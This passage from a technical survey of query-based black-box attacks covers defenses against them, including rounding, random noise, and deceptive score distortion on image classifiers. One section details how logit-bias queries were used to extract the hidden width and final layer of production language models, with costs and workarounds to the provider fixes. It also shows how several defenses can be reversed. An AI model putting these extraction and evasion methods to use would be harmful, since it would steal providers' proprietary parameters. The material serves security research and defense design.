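Quantization rounds each score to one of a fixed set of values, usually described by the number of bits needed to store them. With 8 bits a score can take 256 values, and with 2 bits only four. Aithal and Li compared quantization with white noise, meaning independent random noise added to every score. They ran two targeted attacks on small classifiers of handwritten digits and of 32-by-32-pixel colour photographs, each with ten classes. The attacks were ZOO, which estimates the gradient pixel by pixel, and AutoZOOM, which estimates it using random directions.

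Quantization didn't lower either attack's success rate. ZOO succeeded on 100% of the images in both collections at 8, 4 and 2 bits. White noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 cut its success rate to about 10%, the rate expected from guessing among ten classes.

The result for 2 bits is hard to believe. On the photographs, Aithal and Li measured an average score difference of 0.0002 between two random probes, while neighbouring 2-bit values are about 0.33 apart. Nearly every comparison should therefore have come out as zero, leaving the attack no direction to follow. They acknowledge that coarse quantization stops attacks that look only at the target's score, but argue that attacks comparing it with the highest other score survive. But if each score rounds to the same value at both probes, that comparison is zero too. Their proof gives the rounding error the wrong sign. With the correct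 sign, the error cancels the difference that the attacker is looking for. AutoZOOM's success rate was also identical to the last digit at every level of quantization, as one would expect if the attack had used unquantized scores.

There is still good reason to expect rounding to protect less well than noise. Rounding can hide which of two scores is higher, but it can't reverse them, so an attacker can trust the direction of any difference that appears. Noise often reverses them. With a true difference of 0.002 and scores rounded to 0.01, an attacker using random shifts needs 17 comparisons to be about 98% sure of seeing the right direction. With white noise of standard deviation 0.01, the same confidence takes about 200. Rounding is weaker only against an attacker who knows about it and adjusts the probes. A standard NES attack with very narrow probes might make no progress against rounded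 scores.

Noise has also looked weaker since 2021. Javeri and colleagues tested a classifier of the same kind of small photographs, adding noise to its raw scores before the model converted them to probabilities. An untargeted Square Attack still succeeded on 64.1% of images within 1,000 queries, down from 99.4% without a defense. They compared their own defense with five earlier ones, but not with rounding or top-k access.

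The recent defense most similar to rounding is in *Dashed Line Defense* (Fu, Guo and Luo, 2026). It rounds the top class's lead down to a multiple of a fixed step, then adds an offset designed to mislead the attacker. One choice of settings removes the offset and leaves plain rounding, but the main comparison doesn't include it. Fu, Guo and Luo observe that Square Attack rarely finds a change big enough to cross a step as wide as theirs, which suggests that very coarse rounding would slow an attacker who hadn't prepared for it. A fair test of rounding would let the attacker choose the width of the probes, add random shifts, and switch to a hard-label attack when the scores stop changing.

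## Language-model services that restrict log-probabilities

In early 2024, Google and OpenAI changed the interfaces to their language models because researchers had found a query attack on them. The attack aimed to recover some of a model's exact parameters, which both companies kept secret, rather than make the model give a wrong answer. But it relied on top-k access, as some attacks on image classifiers do.

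A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. To choose the next token, it computes a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary, which may contain 100,000 tokens. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by raising e to the power of each logit and dividing each result by the sum of all the results. Services that show scores usually return the logarithms of these probabilities, called log-probabilities, and only for the few most likely tokens.

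Many services also offered a logit bias, a number that the service adds to the logit of any token the customer picks. OpenAI allowed values from −100 to 100 on up to 300 tokens. Customers use it to block unwanted words or to make the model answer a multiple-choice question with a single letter.

### Why logits reveal a model's width

By the time a language model reaches its final layer, it has condensed the text so far into a list of h numbers. This h is the model's hidden dimension, or width, and it's much smaller than the vocabulary. Meta's LLaMA models, for example, have widths between 4,096 and 8,192 and a vocabulary of 32,000. The final layer is a matrix W with one row per token, and it computes the logits z from the hidden numbers g:

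z = W · g

Tens of thousands of logits therefore depend on a few thousand numbers, so they can't all vary independently. Take a model with a width of two and a vocabulary of four tokens. The logit for "cat" is the first hidden number and the logit for "dog" is the second. "Fish" gets their sum, and "bird" gets twice the first minus the second. Three prompts might give:

| Hidden numbers | cat | dog | fish | bird |
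|---|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 1) | 3 | 1 | 4 | 5 |
| (1, 2) | 1 | 2 | 3 | 0 |
| (5, 0) | 5 | 0 | 5 | 10 |

The third row of logits is twice the first row minus the second. Any further prompt also gives a linear combination of the first two rows, so an attacker who sees only the logits can tell that the width is two. On a real model, the attacker sends random prompts until each new logit vector is a linear combination of the earlier ones, which happens after h prompts.

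Computers round their numbers, so the combinations are never exact. Attackers therefore use singular value decomposition, which measures how far the vectors spread in each independent direction, and look for the point where the spread drops to almost nothing. Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) tested this on six open models with known widths in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, and their estimates were within one of the true width for five. For GPT-2 Small they found 757 instead of 768, because the model uses only 757 directions at its default precision.

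The same calculation recovers the final layer, except for an unknown h-by-h matrix that mixes its columns. More queries cannot fully remove this uncertainty, because a model with a different final layer and matching changes to its earlier layers would produce identical outputs.

### Reading every logit through a list of five

Carlini and colleagues knew of no production service that returned whole logit vectors. OpenAI returned the top five log-probabilities, but customers could use the logit bias to choose which tokens were in the top five.

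Suppose the model's top token for some prompt is "the". The attacker sends the prompt again with a bias B of 20 on "dog", "cat", "fish" and "bird". The four jump to the top of the list and "the" drops to fifth place. Softmax shifts every log-probability in an answer by the same amount, so the shift cancels when the attacker subtracts one from another. With y for a returned log-probability, the gap between the original logits is

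z(dog) − z(the) = y(dog) − y(the) − B

If the service returns −13.44 for "the", the calculation goes like this:

| Token | Returned log-probability | Minus that of "the" | Minus the bias of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| dog | −0.44 | 13.00 | −7.00 |
| cat | −1.44 | 12.00 | −8.00 |
| fish | −2.44 | 11.00 | −9.00 |
| bird | −3.44 | 10.00 | −10.00 |

The attacker now knows that the logit for "dog" is 7 below the logit for "the". An attacker can learn only the differences between logits, because adding the same number to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged, but these differences are enough for the attack.

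Each query gives four new values, so recovering one vector for a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens takes 25,000 queries. Recovering the final layer of a model with a width of 4,096 requires at least 4,096 vectors, or about 100 million queries. Finding only the width takes about 4 million queries, because the attacker needs the logits of only slightly more than 4,096 tokens for each prompt. Carlini and colleagues reduced the number of queries further by using the bias to make the model repeat one token many times and reading four logits at each repetition.

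### What the attackers recovered

Google's PaLM-2 was also vulnerable, but Carlini and colleagues had permission to attack only five production models, all of them OpenAI's. OpenAI confirmed that all five widths were correct and asked the team not to publish two of them.

| Model | Width | Cost of finding the width | Cost of the whole final layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 |
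| babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 | $12 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | withheld | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | withheld | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

The estimates are for models whose final layer the team chose not to extract, to keep it secure.

Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2024), in *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information*, found the same weakness at about the same time. They also had to handle OpenAI's service sometimes giving different answers to the same query, as if several slightly different copies of the model were in use. To identify the copy, they left the two most likely tokens unbiased and measured the gap between their log-probabilities, which left three new values per query. With four copies, this randomness raises the number of queries needed for a full vector from 25,000 to about 133,000.

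"Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information" estimated the width of gpt-3.5-turbo from nearly 6,000 output vectors collected in February 2024. The variation among them dropped off between 4,600 and 4,650 directions, but the paper's guess for the true width was 4,096, because widths are usually powers of two and faulty answers can only make a model look wider. The guess is shaky because it requires around 500 faulty vectors, and babbage-002's confirmed width of 1,536 shows that OpenAI doesn't always use powers of two. The paper's estimate that the model had about 7 billion active parameters depends on the same guess, since it was based on the size of most known models with a width of 4,096.

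Neither team could make much use of its findings. Carlini and colleagues see no immediate practical consequences of learning the final layer, and no obvious way to reach the earlier layers, which are nonlinear. They consider the result important because nobody had previously extracted precise information about the parameters of a deployed model of this kind.

### Fixes that stop the attack and fixes that raise its price

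According to the team's web page, also called *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024), the researchers notified providers in December 2023, Google changed its interface after the standard 90-day disclosure period, and OpenAI followed on March 3, 2024. Both companies restricted the use of logit bias together with log-probabilities. At OpenAI, a bias still affects which token the model picks, but the service now returns log-probabilities as if the customer hadn't set one, so a bias on "dog" no longer puts "dog" on the list of returned tokens.

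Restricting log-probabilities means the attack requires more queries, but doesn't stop it. An attacker can turn off random sampling, so that the service always returns the token with the highest logit, and then raise the bias on "dog" until the answer changes from "the" to "dog". The answer changes at a bias of 7, the same logit gap as before. Hard-label attacks on image classifiers find the decision boundary in the same way.

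Carlini and colleagues measured how many queries each type of access requires per logit, and how many binary digits of the result are correct:

| What the service offers besides the bias | Queries per logit | Correct binary digits |
|---|---|---|
| top five log-probabilities | 0.25 | 23.0 |
| top log-probability only, bias of 0 or −1 | 1.0 | 6.1 |
| no log-probabilities, testing one token at a time | 10.0 | 7.2 |
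| no log-probabilities, testing many tokens at once | 3.7 | 18.0 |

The second row describes an interface much more restrictive than any they expected a provider to adopt, but it still lets an attacker recover token probabilities. Lowering a token's logit by 1 makes every other token slightly more likely. If "dog" has a probability of 0.10, lowering its logit by 1 raises the top token's probability from 0.50 to about 0.534, and the attacker can calculate the 0.10 from that increase. The method is imprecise because lowering an unlikely token's logit barely changes the top token's probability.

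Without log-probabilities, the best attack takes about 15 times as many queries. Carlini and colleagues estimate that it costs about ten times as much, which would raise the cost of extracting gpt-3.5-turbo's final layer to between $20,000 and $80,000. Better methods probably won't reduce the number of queries much. Each answer contains only one token and so carries little information, and under simplified assumptions the team's best attack uses at most twice the minimum number of queries.

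A company that wanted the layer could afford that price, and Finlayson and colleagues point out that only one attacker has to pay it. Once someone has enough vectors to express any output of the model as a combination of them, the first 4,096 logits of a new vector determine the rest. Each new vector then takes about one twenty-fourth as many queries, and the attacker can publish the original vectors for others to use.

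Removing the logit bias stops the attack. Anthropic had never offered a logit bias, so its models weren't exposed. Finlayson and colleagues knew of no way to recover full vectors without one. However, Carlini and colleagues warn that other settings might leak logits, such as temperature, which controls how random the model's choices are.

Carlini and colleagues also suggest replacing the bias with a list of blocked tokens. This should work if the list has to be short or doesn't affect the returned scores. Otherwise, a customer could block the top four tokens, see the fifth alongside the next four, and continue down the vocabulary.

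A provider can also change the model's final layer. A layer that isn't a single linear step would let the logits vary independently, but Finlayson and colleagues note that this requires training a new model. An easier change is to add extra directions to the existing layer and fill them with noise too weak to affect the answers. Carlini and colleagues used this method to make GPT-2 Small appear to have a width of 1,024. It misleads the attacker about the width but doesn't hide the logits.

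Limiting the number of biased queries per prompt is difficult. The limit can't depend on the model's width, because an attacker could then work out the width from the limit. The provider would also have to count queries across all customers, since one attacker may control many accounts.

### What the services return in 2026, and what customers lost

OpenAI's API reference still lists both log-probabilities and a logit bias from −100 to 100, but the company's newest models probably don't return log-probabilities. GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 accept requests for them only when reasoning, the working-out that a model does before it answers, is switched off. OpenAI's guide says that reasoning can't be switched off in GPT-6 Astra, its flagship, or GPT-6.1 Sol, so neither model returns log-probabilities if the earlier rule still applies. *OpenAI Chat Completions API Reference*, an unofficial set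 of notes last checked in March 2026, also lists temperature as unavailable on reasoning models up to GPT-5, which would close another route that worried Carlini and colleagues.

In July 2025, Dong (2025) announced in *Unlock Gemini's reasoning* that Gemini models on Vertex AI, Google's cloud service, would officially return log-probabilities for the chosen token and its top alternatives. A developer posting in *Logprobs is not enabled for Gemini models* had already been frustrated by a year of irregular access. In 2026 another developer, J_Kvt, reported in *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models* that log-probabilities worked on Gemini 2.5 Flash but not on Gemini 3.1 Pro or 3.6 Flash. The reply on Google's forum was that this was intended, and that log-probabilities "are no longer returned for 3.X models". The reply gave no reason, so it is unclear whether extraction attacks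 influenced the decision.

Ordinary customers noticed OpenAI's change in March 2024. One reported in *Logit_bias does not work now* that they had been setting the bias to 100 on a few tokens so that the list of log-probabilities would contain only those. Doing this with the letters A to E, for example, showed the probability the model assigned to each answer to a multiple-choice question. After the change, an answer with a low probability could be missing from the list.

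OpenAI partly made up for this by letting users request the top 20 log-probabilities instead of five, as users reported in *Does logit_bias remove tokens from top_logprobs?* The longer list doesn't bring back the cheap attack, because the customer can't choose which tokens are on it, but it can leak other information. *What do your logits know?* (2026) reports that the top 20 logits often reveal properties of the input that weren't part of the question. A classifier trained on as few as 100 examples could recover some of these properties more often than chance.

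Customers also lost a way to check on their provider. Each model's logits stay within their own small space, which Finlayson and colleagues propose using as a signature. They took a logit vector from one checkpoint of a small open model, Pythia-70m, and found that it fitted that checkpoint's space but not those of the checkpoints just before and after it. A customer with such a signature could notice when a provider silently changed the model. If the logits changed but the space didn't, the provider had probably rewritten a hidden prompt or retrained only part of the model, while a new space would suggest full retraining. Customers could also catch a company selling someone else's open model as its own. All of these checks need full logit vectors, so any defense that withholds them from attackers also prevents customers from running the checks.

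## Adding random noise to inputs and answers

Unlike rounding, random noise can reverse the order of two nearly equal scores, which sends the attacker in the wrong direction. Three teams studied this defense in 2021 and a fourth did in 2023. All four also tested it against attackers who average repeated answers.

### Three places to put the noise

Write f(x) for the model's scores on an image x. Let v be a list of random numbers from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, which the provider draws again for every query. The provider can add them at three points:

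| Where the noise goes | What the service returns |
|---|---|
| on the input | f(x + νv) |
| on the answer | f(x) + σv |
| on internal features | g(h(x) + τv) |

Qin and colleagues add noise to the input and call this Random Noise Defense. Byun, Go and Kim (2021) use the same formula in *On the Effectiveness of Small Input Noise for Defending Against Query-based Black-Box*, where they call it Small Noise Defense and note that it takes one extra line of code. Aithal and Li add noise to the answer. In *Understanding the Robustness of Randomized Feature Defense Against Query-Based Adversarial Attacks*, Nguyen, Lao and colleagues (2023) add it inside the model. In their formula, h stands for the earlier layers, which turn the image into a list of internal numbers called features, and g for the later layers, which turn the features into scores.

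Small amounts of noise lower accuracy only slightly. In Byun and colleagues' tests, input noise of 0.01, about 2.5 of the 255 brightness steps, lowered a ResNet-50's accuracy on ImageNet from 76.1% to 75.5%, and noise of 0.02 lowered it to 73.9%. Aithal and Li saw almost no loss of accuracy from adding noise of up to 0.02 to the answer. Nguyen and colleagues first decided how much accuracy to give up, one or two points on ImageNet, and then compared feature noise with input noise at roughly that loss.

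### Why a little noise is enough

In the two-pixel model, the two narrow probes score 0.401 and 0.399 for "dog". If the provider adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 to every score, the noise in the difference between the two probes has a standard deviation of 0.01 × √2 = 0.014, seven times the true difference of 0.002. The wrong probe looks better 44% of the time, so the comparison is little better than a coin toss. But the noise would have to close the gap between 0.60 for "cat" and 0.40 for "dog" to change the label, and that gap is 14 standard deviations wide, so an honest customer will never see the label change.

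Noise of 0.01 on each pixel does much the same, since it moves the dog score by about 0.009. The attacker's own probe also goes through the input, so what counts is the ratio of the provider's noise ν to the size of the probe μ, as Qin and colleagues argue. If the score follows a straight line and the attacker compares f(x + μu) with f(x) for random u, the share of comparisons that point the wrong way is

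(1/π) · arctan(√2 · ν/μ)

That is 4.5% if the noise is a tenth of the probe's size, 30% if they are equal, and 49% if the noise is twenty times as large.

Noise also disrupts hard-label attacks, which use only the model's predicted labels and not its scores. Byun and colleagues found that input noise of 0.01 changed the label of only 2.1% of ordinary small photographs, but about 25% of the images used as queries in four such attacks. Most of the queries in these attacks are close to the decision boundary.

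### Attacks that take no account of the noise

Noise looks very effective against attackers who don't adapt to it. Byun and colleagues ran six attacks on ImageNet with an l2 budget of 5 and a limit of 20,000 queries. Input noise of 0.01 cut their average success rate from 87.9% to 10.0%, and HopSkipJump's from 99.6% to 8.4%. A seventh attack, which takes its search directions from substitute models, still succeeded on 61.2% of images because it relies less on the model's answers and is therefore less affected by noise in them.

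Feature noise usually defended better than input noise for the same loss of accuracy. Nguyen and colleagues ran Square Attack for 10,000 queries on VGG19, an older image classifier, trained on small photographs. Its accuracy under attack was almost zero without a defense, 27.1% with input noise and 58.4% with feature noise. Each kind of noise lowered accuracy on unaltered images by a little over one point. On ImageNet, feature noise was ahead by only a few points. Nguyen and colleagues argue that noise in deeper layers can disturb the attacker's comparisons more before ordinary labels start to change. They also found that this disturbance grows as an image gets closer to being adversarial. But input noise was better against SignFlip, a hard-label attack, where the same type of classifier had 86.0% accuracy with input noise and 76.5% with feature noise.

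### Averaging the noise away

Suppose each answer carries independent noise with standard deviation σ. The sum of n answers has a variance of nσ². Dividing the sum by n divides the variance by n², which leaves σ²/n, so the noise in the average has a standard deviation of σ/√n. An attacker who compares two such averages faces noise of

σ · √(2/n)

With σ = 0.01 and n = 200, the standard error is 0.01 × √0.01 = 0.001. The true difference of 0.002 is twice that, so the attacker picks the right direction about 98% of the time, but the comparison takes 400 queries instead of two. If every comparison in the median NES attack needed 400 queries, the attack would take 2.3 million queries and cost about $5,500 instead of $22 at Clarifai's old price.

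An attacker can usually overcome the noise with far fewer queries by widening the probe. For 98% confidence, the attacker needs 8(σ/D)² queries at each point, where σ is the standard deviation of the noise and D is the true difference between the scores at the two points. A wider probe makes D larger. If the probe in the two-pixel model is ten times as wide, D is 0.02 and two queries per point are enough, a hundredth as many as before. Real scores curve, which limits how far the attacker can widen the probe. Qin and colleagues report that widening NES's probe from 0.01 to 0.05 raised its failure rate on ImageNet from 5.1% to 22.8%.

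NES already does a lot of averaging, because each estimate uses 50 queries to explore 25 random directions, and the noise cancels across directions just as it does across repeats. A new direction also gives the attacker new information about the model, so repeating an old one wastes queries. Square Attack keeps or discards each square after a single comparison, so one wrong answer can make it keep a bad change. If both attacks have a fixed number of queries, repeating queries should therefore help Square Attack and harm NES.

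This happened when Nguyen and colleagues let attackers average ten answers. The table shows the share of small photographs that VGG19 still classified correctly after 10,000 queries. SignHunter, in the second row, searches over the perturbation's plus and minus signs.

| Attack | Input noise, no averaging | Input noise, ten answers | Feature noise, no averaging | Feature noise, ten answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
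| Square Attack | 27.1% | 3.2% | 58.4% | 23.1% |
| SignHunter | 21.8% | 7.6% | 42.4% | 17.0% |
| NES | 58.0% | 78.8% | 77.9% | 86.0% |

Ten repeats were enough to remove nearly all the protection that input noise gave against Square Attack, without a single extra query.

### The limit that Random Noise Defense claims

Qin and colleagues tested averages of one, five and ten answers against input noise of 0.02, and concluded that averaging has a limited effect. Within 10,000 queries on ImageNet, ten repeats cut Square Attack's failure rate from 35.3% to 17.1%, while NES's rose slightly, from 76.2% to 78.1%. Even with 100,000 queries and ten repeats, NES failed on 69.1% of images. But the noise was 20 times the size of NES's probes, which was 0.001. Averaging ten answers lowers that ratio only to about 6, so the test provides little evidence about an attacker who also widens the probe.

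Qin and colleagues' final comparison is fairer because they tuned the probe size and the number of repeats for each attack. The success rates below are for untargeted attacks on an ImageNet ResNet-50, limited to 10,000 queries and an l-infinity budget of 0.05. The Bandit attack is a relative of NES that reuses earlier gradient estimates.

| | No defense | Noise of 0.02 | Noise of 0.05, model fine-tuned on noisy images | Noise of 0.05, model trained on adversarial examples |
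|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy without an attack | 74.9% | 73.0% | 71.2% | 58.2% |
| Square Attack | 100% | 89.9% | 85.4% | 61.4% |
| NES | 100% | 75.5% | 57.9% | 13.6% |
| SignHunter | 97.0% | 68.6% | 65.2% | 36.8% |
| Bandit | 98.0% | 46.4% | 39.7% | 19.0% |

Noise of 0.02 barely slowed Square Attack, raising the average number of queries in a successful run from 77 to 82. Fine-tuning the model on noisy images lets it tolerate more noise, which raised the average to about 1,000. Noise did more for a model trained on adversarial examples, reducing Square Attack's success rate from 84.1% to 61.4%, although the model was much less accurate with both defenses.

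Qin and colleagues also derive a bound on the error of an averaging attack. One term in it, proportional to ν⁴/μ², remains however many answers the attacker averages, which they take to mean that averaging can't fully undo the defense. But this is an upper bound, so it doesn't show that any error must remain. With unlimited repeats, the noise averages out and the attacker sees the model's average score around each image. That average is a fixed, smooth function whose slope the attacker can follow.

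Byun and colleagues object that this average differs from f(x) because neural networks aren't linear. Their example is the sum of the squares of all the numbers in an image. For a black image of 224 by 224 pixels the sum is 0, but noise of 0.01 raises its average to about 15. The noise adds the same 15 for every other image, so the error cancels when the attacker subtracts one average from another. In a real network it wouldn't cancel exactly. But the attacker has to fool the noisy service, not the noiseless model behind it, so the service's average answer is a sensible target.

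In their own test, averaging began to help once the attacker could send enough queries. They ran HopSkipJump on small photographs with input noise of 0.01. Without repeats, the attack stalled, succeeding on 29.0% of images at 50,000 queries and 31.0% at 200,000. When the attacker sent each query 20 times and took the most common label, the success rate at 200,000 queries rose to 46.6%. With a total of only 10,000 queries, repeating each one five times made the attack worse. Without noise, HopSkipJump had succeeded on 89.2% of images within 10,000 queries, so the defense considerably increased the number of queries an attacker needed. At Clarifai's old rate, an attack using 200,000 queries would cost about $470 and succeed slightly less than half the time.

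### The claim of a million queries

Aithal and Li make the strongest claim for noise, that adding it to the answer with a standard deviation of 0.01 or less can stop attackers who have a million queries, on handwritten digits, small photographs and ImageNet. They base this on a calculation for targeted NES attacks, where the number of queries grows with the square of the ratio of the noise to the true difference, as it does for averaging. They calculate that with noise of 0.01, an attack on the small photographs would take about 5,000 times as many queries, so one that took 1,000 would take five million. For ImageNet, they calculate up to 10¹⁵ queries.

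The ImageNet figure depends on probes of 0.00001, a hundredth of the size that Ilyas and colleagues used. According to Aithal and Li's formula, probes of the larger size could reduce the number of queries by a factor of up to 10,000. The calculation also describes only the start of an ordinary targeted attack, when the target's score is still close to zero.

Only three of the score-based attacks they tested had a limit of a million queries: NES, its partial-information version and GenAttack, a genetic search. All three were targeted and run on ImageNet. With noise of 0.01, NES succeeded on 2% of images and the other two on none, but all three used their default settings. The Boundary Attack, run untargeted in the same tests, contradicts the claim. It used about 1.06 million queries per image and still succeeded on 88% of the small photographs at that noise level, with perturbations hardly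 larger than without noise. Raising the noise to 0.1 cut its success rate to 9%.

Aithal and Li also tried up to 1,000 repeats of each query, using AutoZOOM. At noise of 0.01, AutoZOOM's success rate on the small photographs rose only from 19.6% to 29.7%, and they concluded that the defense withstands averaging. Their other results suggest that averaging reduced the noise as expected. Averaging a hundred repeats should cut noise of 0.01 to about 0.001. AutoZOOM succeeded on 27.5% of images with the hundred repeats, and on 31.2% with noise of 0.001 and no repeats. The same check at noise of 0.0001 gives 58.7% and 56.8%, though the rates match less closely for handwritten digits at the lower noise level. AutoZOOM was comparing scores so close together that even the reduced noise swamped the difference.

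A simpler attack may get past the defense. When Aithal and Li tested score-based attacks, they adjusted the noisy scores so that the top class never changed. This protects accuracy, but it also gives the attacker an exact label for every query, which is enough for a simple hard-label attack such as DPAttack. Aithal and Li dropped the adjustment for their hard-label tests, so they never tested the same version of the defense against both kinds of attack.

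Neither they nor Byun and colleagues tested Square Attack. That attack did best against noise in Qin and colleagues' comparison and still succeeded on most images in Javeri and colleagues' test.

### Noise fixed by a secret key

Averaging repeated queries works only if the noise is different each time. A provider can prevent averaging from working by computing the noise from the queried image. It feeds the image and a secret key into a cryptographic function and uses the output as its random numbers. The same image then always gets the same noise, so an attacker who sends it 200 times gets the same answer each time. Honest customers also benefit, because they get consistent answers to the same query. The defense also stops an attacker from resubmitting an unreliable adversarial example until it works.

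But the attacker only has to avoid sending exactly the same image twice. Changing one number by one brightness step produces completely different noise and almost the same score. A colour image of 299 by 299 pixels contains 268,203 numbers, most of which can go up or down, so there are roughly half a million such variants. The attacker adds the same tiny change w to both probes and averages the difference

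f(x + σu + w) − f(x − σu + w)

over 200 different choices of w. In the two-pixel model, where the score follows a straight line, the true difference is 0.002 for every w. The comparison therefore takes 400 queries, as it does against fresh noise. In a real model the score's curvature adds a small error, which stays small as long as w does.

The provider could respond by giving similar images the same noise, for example by rounding each image coarsely before applying the key. But then both probes usually get the same noise, which cancels when the attacker subtracts one score from the other. If the noise is 0.007, the probes score 0.408 and 0.406, and the attacker recovers the difference of 0.002 from two queries.

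Noise that varied gradually from image to image would fall between these cases. It could create false slopes that mislead an attacker who compares only very similar images. The attacker could get around this by averaging over images further apart, where the false slopes point in different directions, or by taking larger steps. Noise of 0.01 can hide a change in the dog score from 0.399 to 0.401, but not one from 0.40 to 0.51.

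## Changing scores to mislead the attacker

Random noise makes an attacker's score comparisons unreliable, but on average they still lead the attacker in the right direction. A provider can instead distort the scores by a fixed rule, so that the comparisons mislead the attacker while the predicted label stays the same. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2022) proposed such a defense, called AAA, in *Adversarial Attack on Attackers*.

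### A lead that grows when it should shrink

AAA distorts the number that Square Attack tries to shrink, the top class's lead over the runner-up, measured in logits rather than probabilities. It divides the possible leads into blocks of width τ, normally 6, and reverses the direction inside each block. If l is the true lead and c is the middle of its block, then

c = (⌊l/τ⌋ + 1/2) · τ

returned lead = c − α · (l − c)

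where ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down and α is normally 1. Suppose "cat" leads "dog" by 5.5. The middle of the block is 3, so the service returns a lead of 0.5. If the attacker then finds a change that cuts the true lead to 4.5, the service returns 1.5. The attack seems to have lost ground, and Square Attack throws the change away.

This is the linear version. A second version, AAA-sine, adds a wave to the true lead:

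returned lead = l − ατ · sin(π(1 − 2(l − c)/τ))

with α at 0.7. The two versions return these leads:

| True lead | AAA-linear | AAA-sine |
|---|---|---|
| 6.5 | 11.5 | 8.6 |
| 5.5 | 0.5 | 3.4 |
| 4.5 | 1.5 | 0.3 |
| 3.0 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| 1.5 | 4.5 | 5.7 |
| 0.5 | 5.5 | 2.6 |

AAA-linear has a sudden drop between blocks, from 11.5 to 0.5 in the table, which could reveal the defense. AAA-sine has no such drop. An attacker who follows the returned lead gets stuck where the true lead is about 4.3, because the returned lead rises as the true lead falls from there to about 1.7. The attacker can escape only by changing the label outright or by finding a single change big enough to skip the rise.

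### Keeping the confidence scores useful

Honest customers want calibrated scores, which means that about 80% of the answers given with 80% confidence should be right. AAA therefore adjusts the logits to come close to two targets at once, by minimizing

|lead − target lead| + β · |confidence − target confidence|

with β at 5. The target lead comes from the formulas above. The target confidence comes from temperature scaling, a standard correction that divides all logits by a constant chosen on separate test images. The adjustment adds about 0.15 milliseconds per image.

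The average gap between confidence and accuracy fell from 3.5 to 2.5 percentage points on small photographs, and by about one point on two ImageNet classifiers. The undefended models had no temperature scaling, which may explain the whole improvement. Dashtbani, Dousti Gandomani and Sadeghzadeh (2026), in *Random Logit Scaling*, measured a smaller drop for AAA-sine on another classifier, from 2.7 to 2.2 points.

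An average can hide large errors on difficult images. Suppose a ten-class model gives "cat" a lead of only 0.5 over "dog", so its confidence in "cat" is at most 62%. AAA-linear's target lead is 5.5, which would put that confidence at 96% or more. For such images, the defense must either reduce the false lead or make the confidence less accurate.

AAA-linear did very well against attackers who didn't adapt. Chen and colleagues ran Square Attack for 2,500 queries on small photographs, with an l-infinity budget of 8/255, or about 0.03. The classifier's accuracy fell to 0.1% without a defense, 49.2% with input noise, 67.4% with adversarial training and 80.6% with AAA-linear. Accuracy on unaltered images stayed at about 95%. QueryNet, an attack that trains substitute models on the target's answers, reduced accuracy with AAA-linear to 49.6%.

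### Attackers who turn around

Chen and colleagues also tested attackers who search in the opposite direction. Within 100 queries, these attackers cut AAA-linear's accuracy from 81.4% to 57.3%, while AAA-sine's stayed above 76%. The researchers argued that a real attacker wouldn't know which defense the provider uses, but under Kerckhoffs's rule, defenders shouldn't rely on that kind of secrecy.

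Fu and colleagues allowed the attacker 2,500 queries and used a better search strategy. Their attack tries to lower the returned lead until several attempts in a row fail, then tries to raise it until that fails too, and keeps alternating. This gets it past the rises in AAA-sine's curve. The table shows the accuracy of RegNet-Y, an ImageNet classifier, on images it originally got right, with a budget of 0.05. The last row is Fu and colleagues' own Dashed Line Defense. The last column is simulated annealing, which sometimes accepts a worse image to escape a dead end.

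| Defense | Square Attack | Alternating direction | Simulated annealing |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.1% | 6.9% | 61.5% |
| AAA-linear | 79.9% | 17.5% | 68.5% |
| AAA-sine | 61.7% | 41.5% | 62.6% |
| Dashed Line Defense | 76.4% | 77.7% | 66.3% |

Dashtbani and colleagues had the same idea and called it the Pendulum attack. On small photographs, with up to 10,000 queries, it raised the success rate against AAA-sine from 45.8% to 81.4%. Its successful attacks took 2,946 queries on average, compared with 115 for the ordinary attack, partly because the ordinary attack succeeded only on the easier images. AAA-sine therefore still raises the cost of an attack, from 27 cents to about $7 at Clarifai's old price.

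### Reversing the distortion

Neither attack works out the rule and reverses it, and there may be no published test of one that does. In theory, AAA-linear is easy to reverse, because applying its formula a second time gives back the true lead, though only approximately, since the defense also adjusts for calibration. For example, a returned lead of 5.5 lies in the block whose middle is 3, so the true lead is about 0.5. The attacker can find the block width by watching the label, because the returned lead is close to 6 just before the label changes. AAA-sine is harder to reverse. True leads of about 0.6, 3.0 and 5.4 all come back as 3.0, so the attacker has to keep track of which part of the curve the search has reached.

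Fu and colleagues designed the Dashed Line Defense to stop attackers who alternate. It also uses blocks of width 6. If r is the distance of the true lead above the start of its block, the service returns the start of the block plus one of two amounts:

upper line: 1.8 + 0.7r

lower line: 1.8 − 0.3r

The defense switches between the lines every 2% of the block, so a small improvement can make the returned lead jump up or down. The attacker can still tell which line an answer came from, although Fu and colleagues argue otherwise, because the upper line always gives at least 1.8 and the lower line at most 1.8. In the first block, a returned lead of 3.9 must come from the upper line, so r is (3.9 − 1.8) / 0.7 = 3.0. A returned lead of 0.9 must come from the lower line, which also gives r = 3.0. An attacker who knows the block width and the two lines can recover the true lead and run Square Attack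 as usual.

Fu and colleagues did not try this in their tests. Simulated annealing did best against their defense, but it is a weak attack that left the classifier with 61.5% accuracy even without a defense.

Dashtbani and colleagues' own defense, Random Logit Scaling, multiplies all the logits by a new random number for each query, drawn from a range such as 0.5 to 1,000. On small photographs it cut Square Attack's success rate from 100% to 43.1%. In a separate test, averaging ten answers raised the rate only from 36.3% to 42.5%. The service returns the scaled logits, so an attacker can do better than averaging by comparing the logits within each answer. Logits of 3, 1 and 0.5 might come back as 6, 2 and 1, or as 30, 10 and 5, but the first class's lead over the second is always 0.8 times its lead over the third. Because the random multiplier cancels out of this ratio, the attacker can search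 for changes to the image that bring the ratio to zero, where the label changes.

### Ignoring the scores

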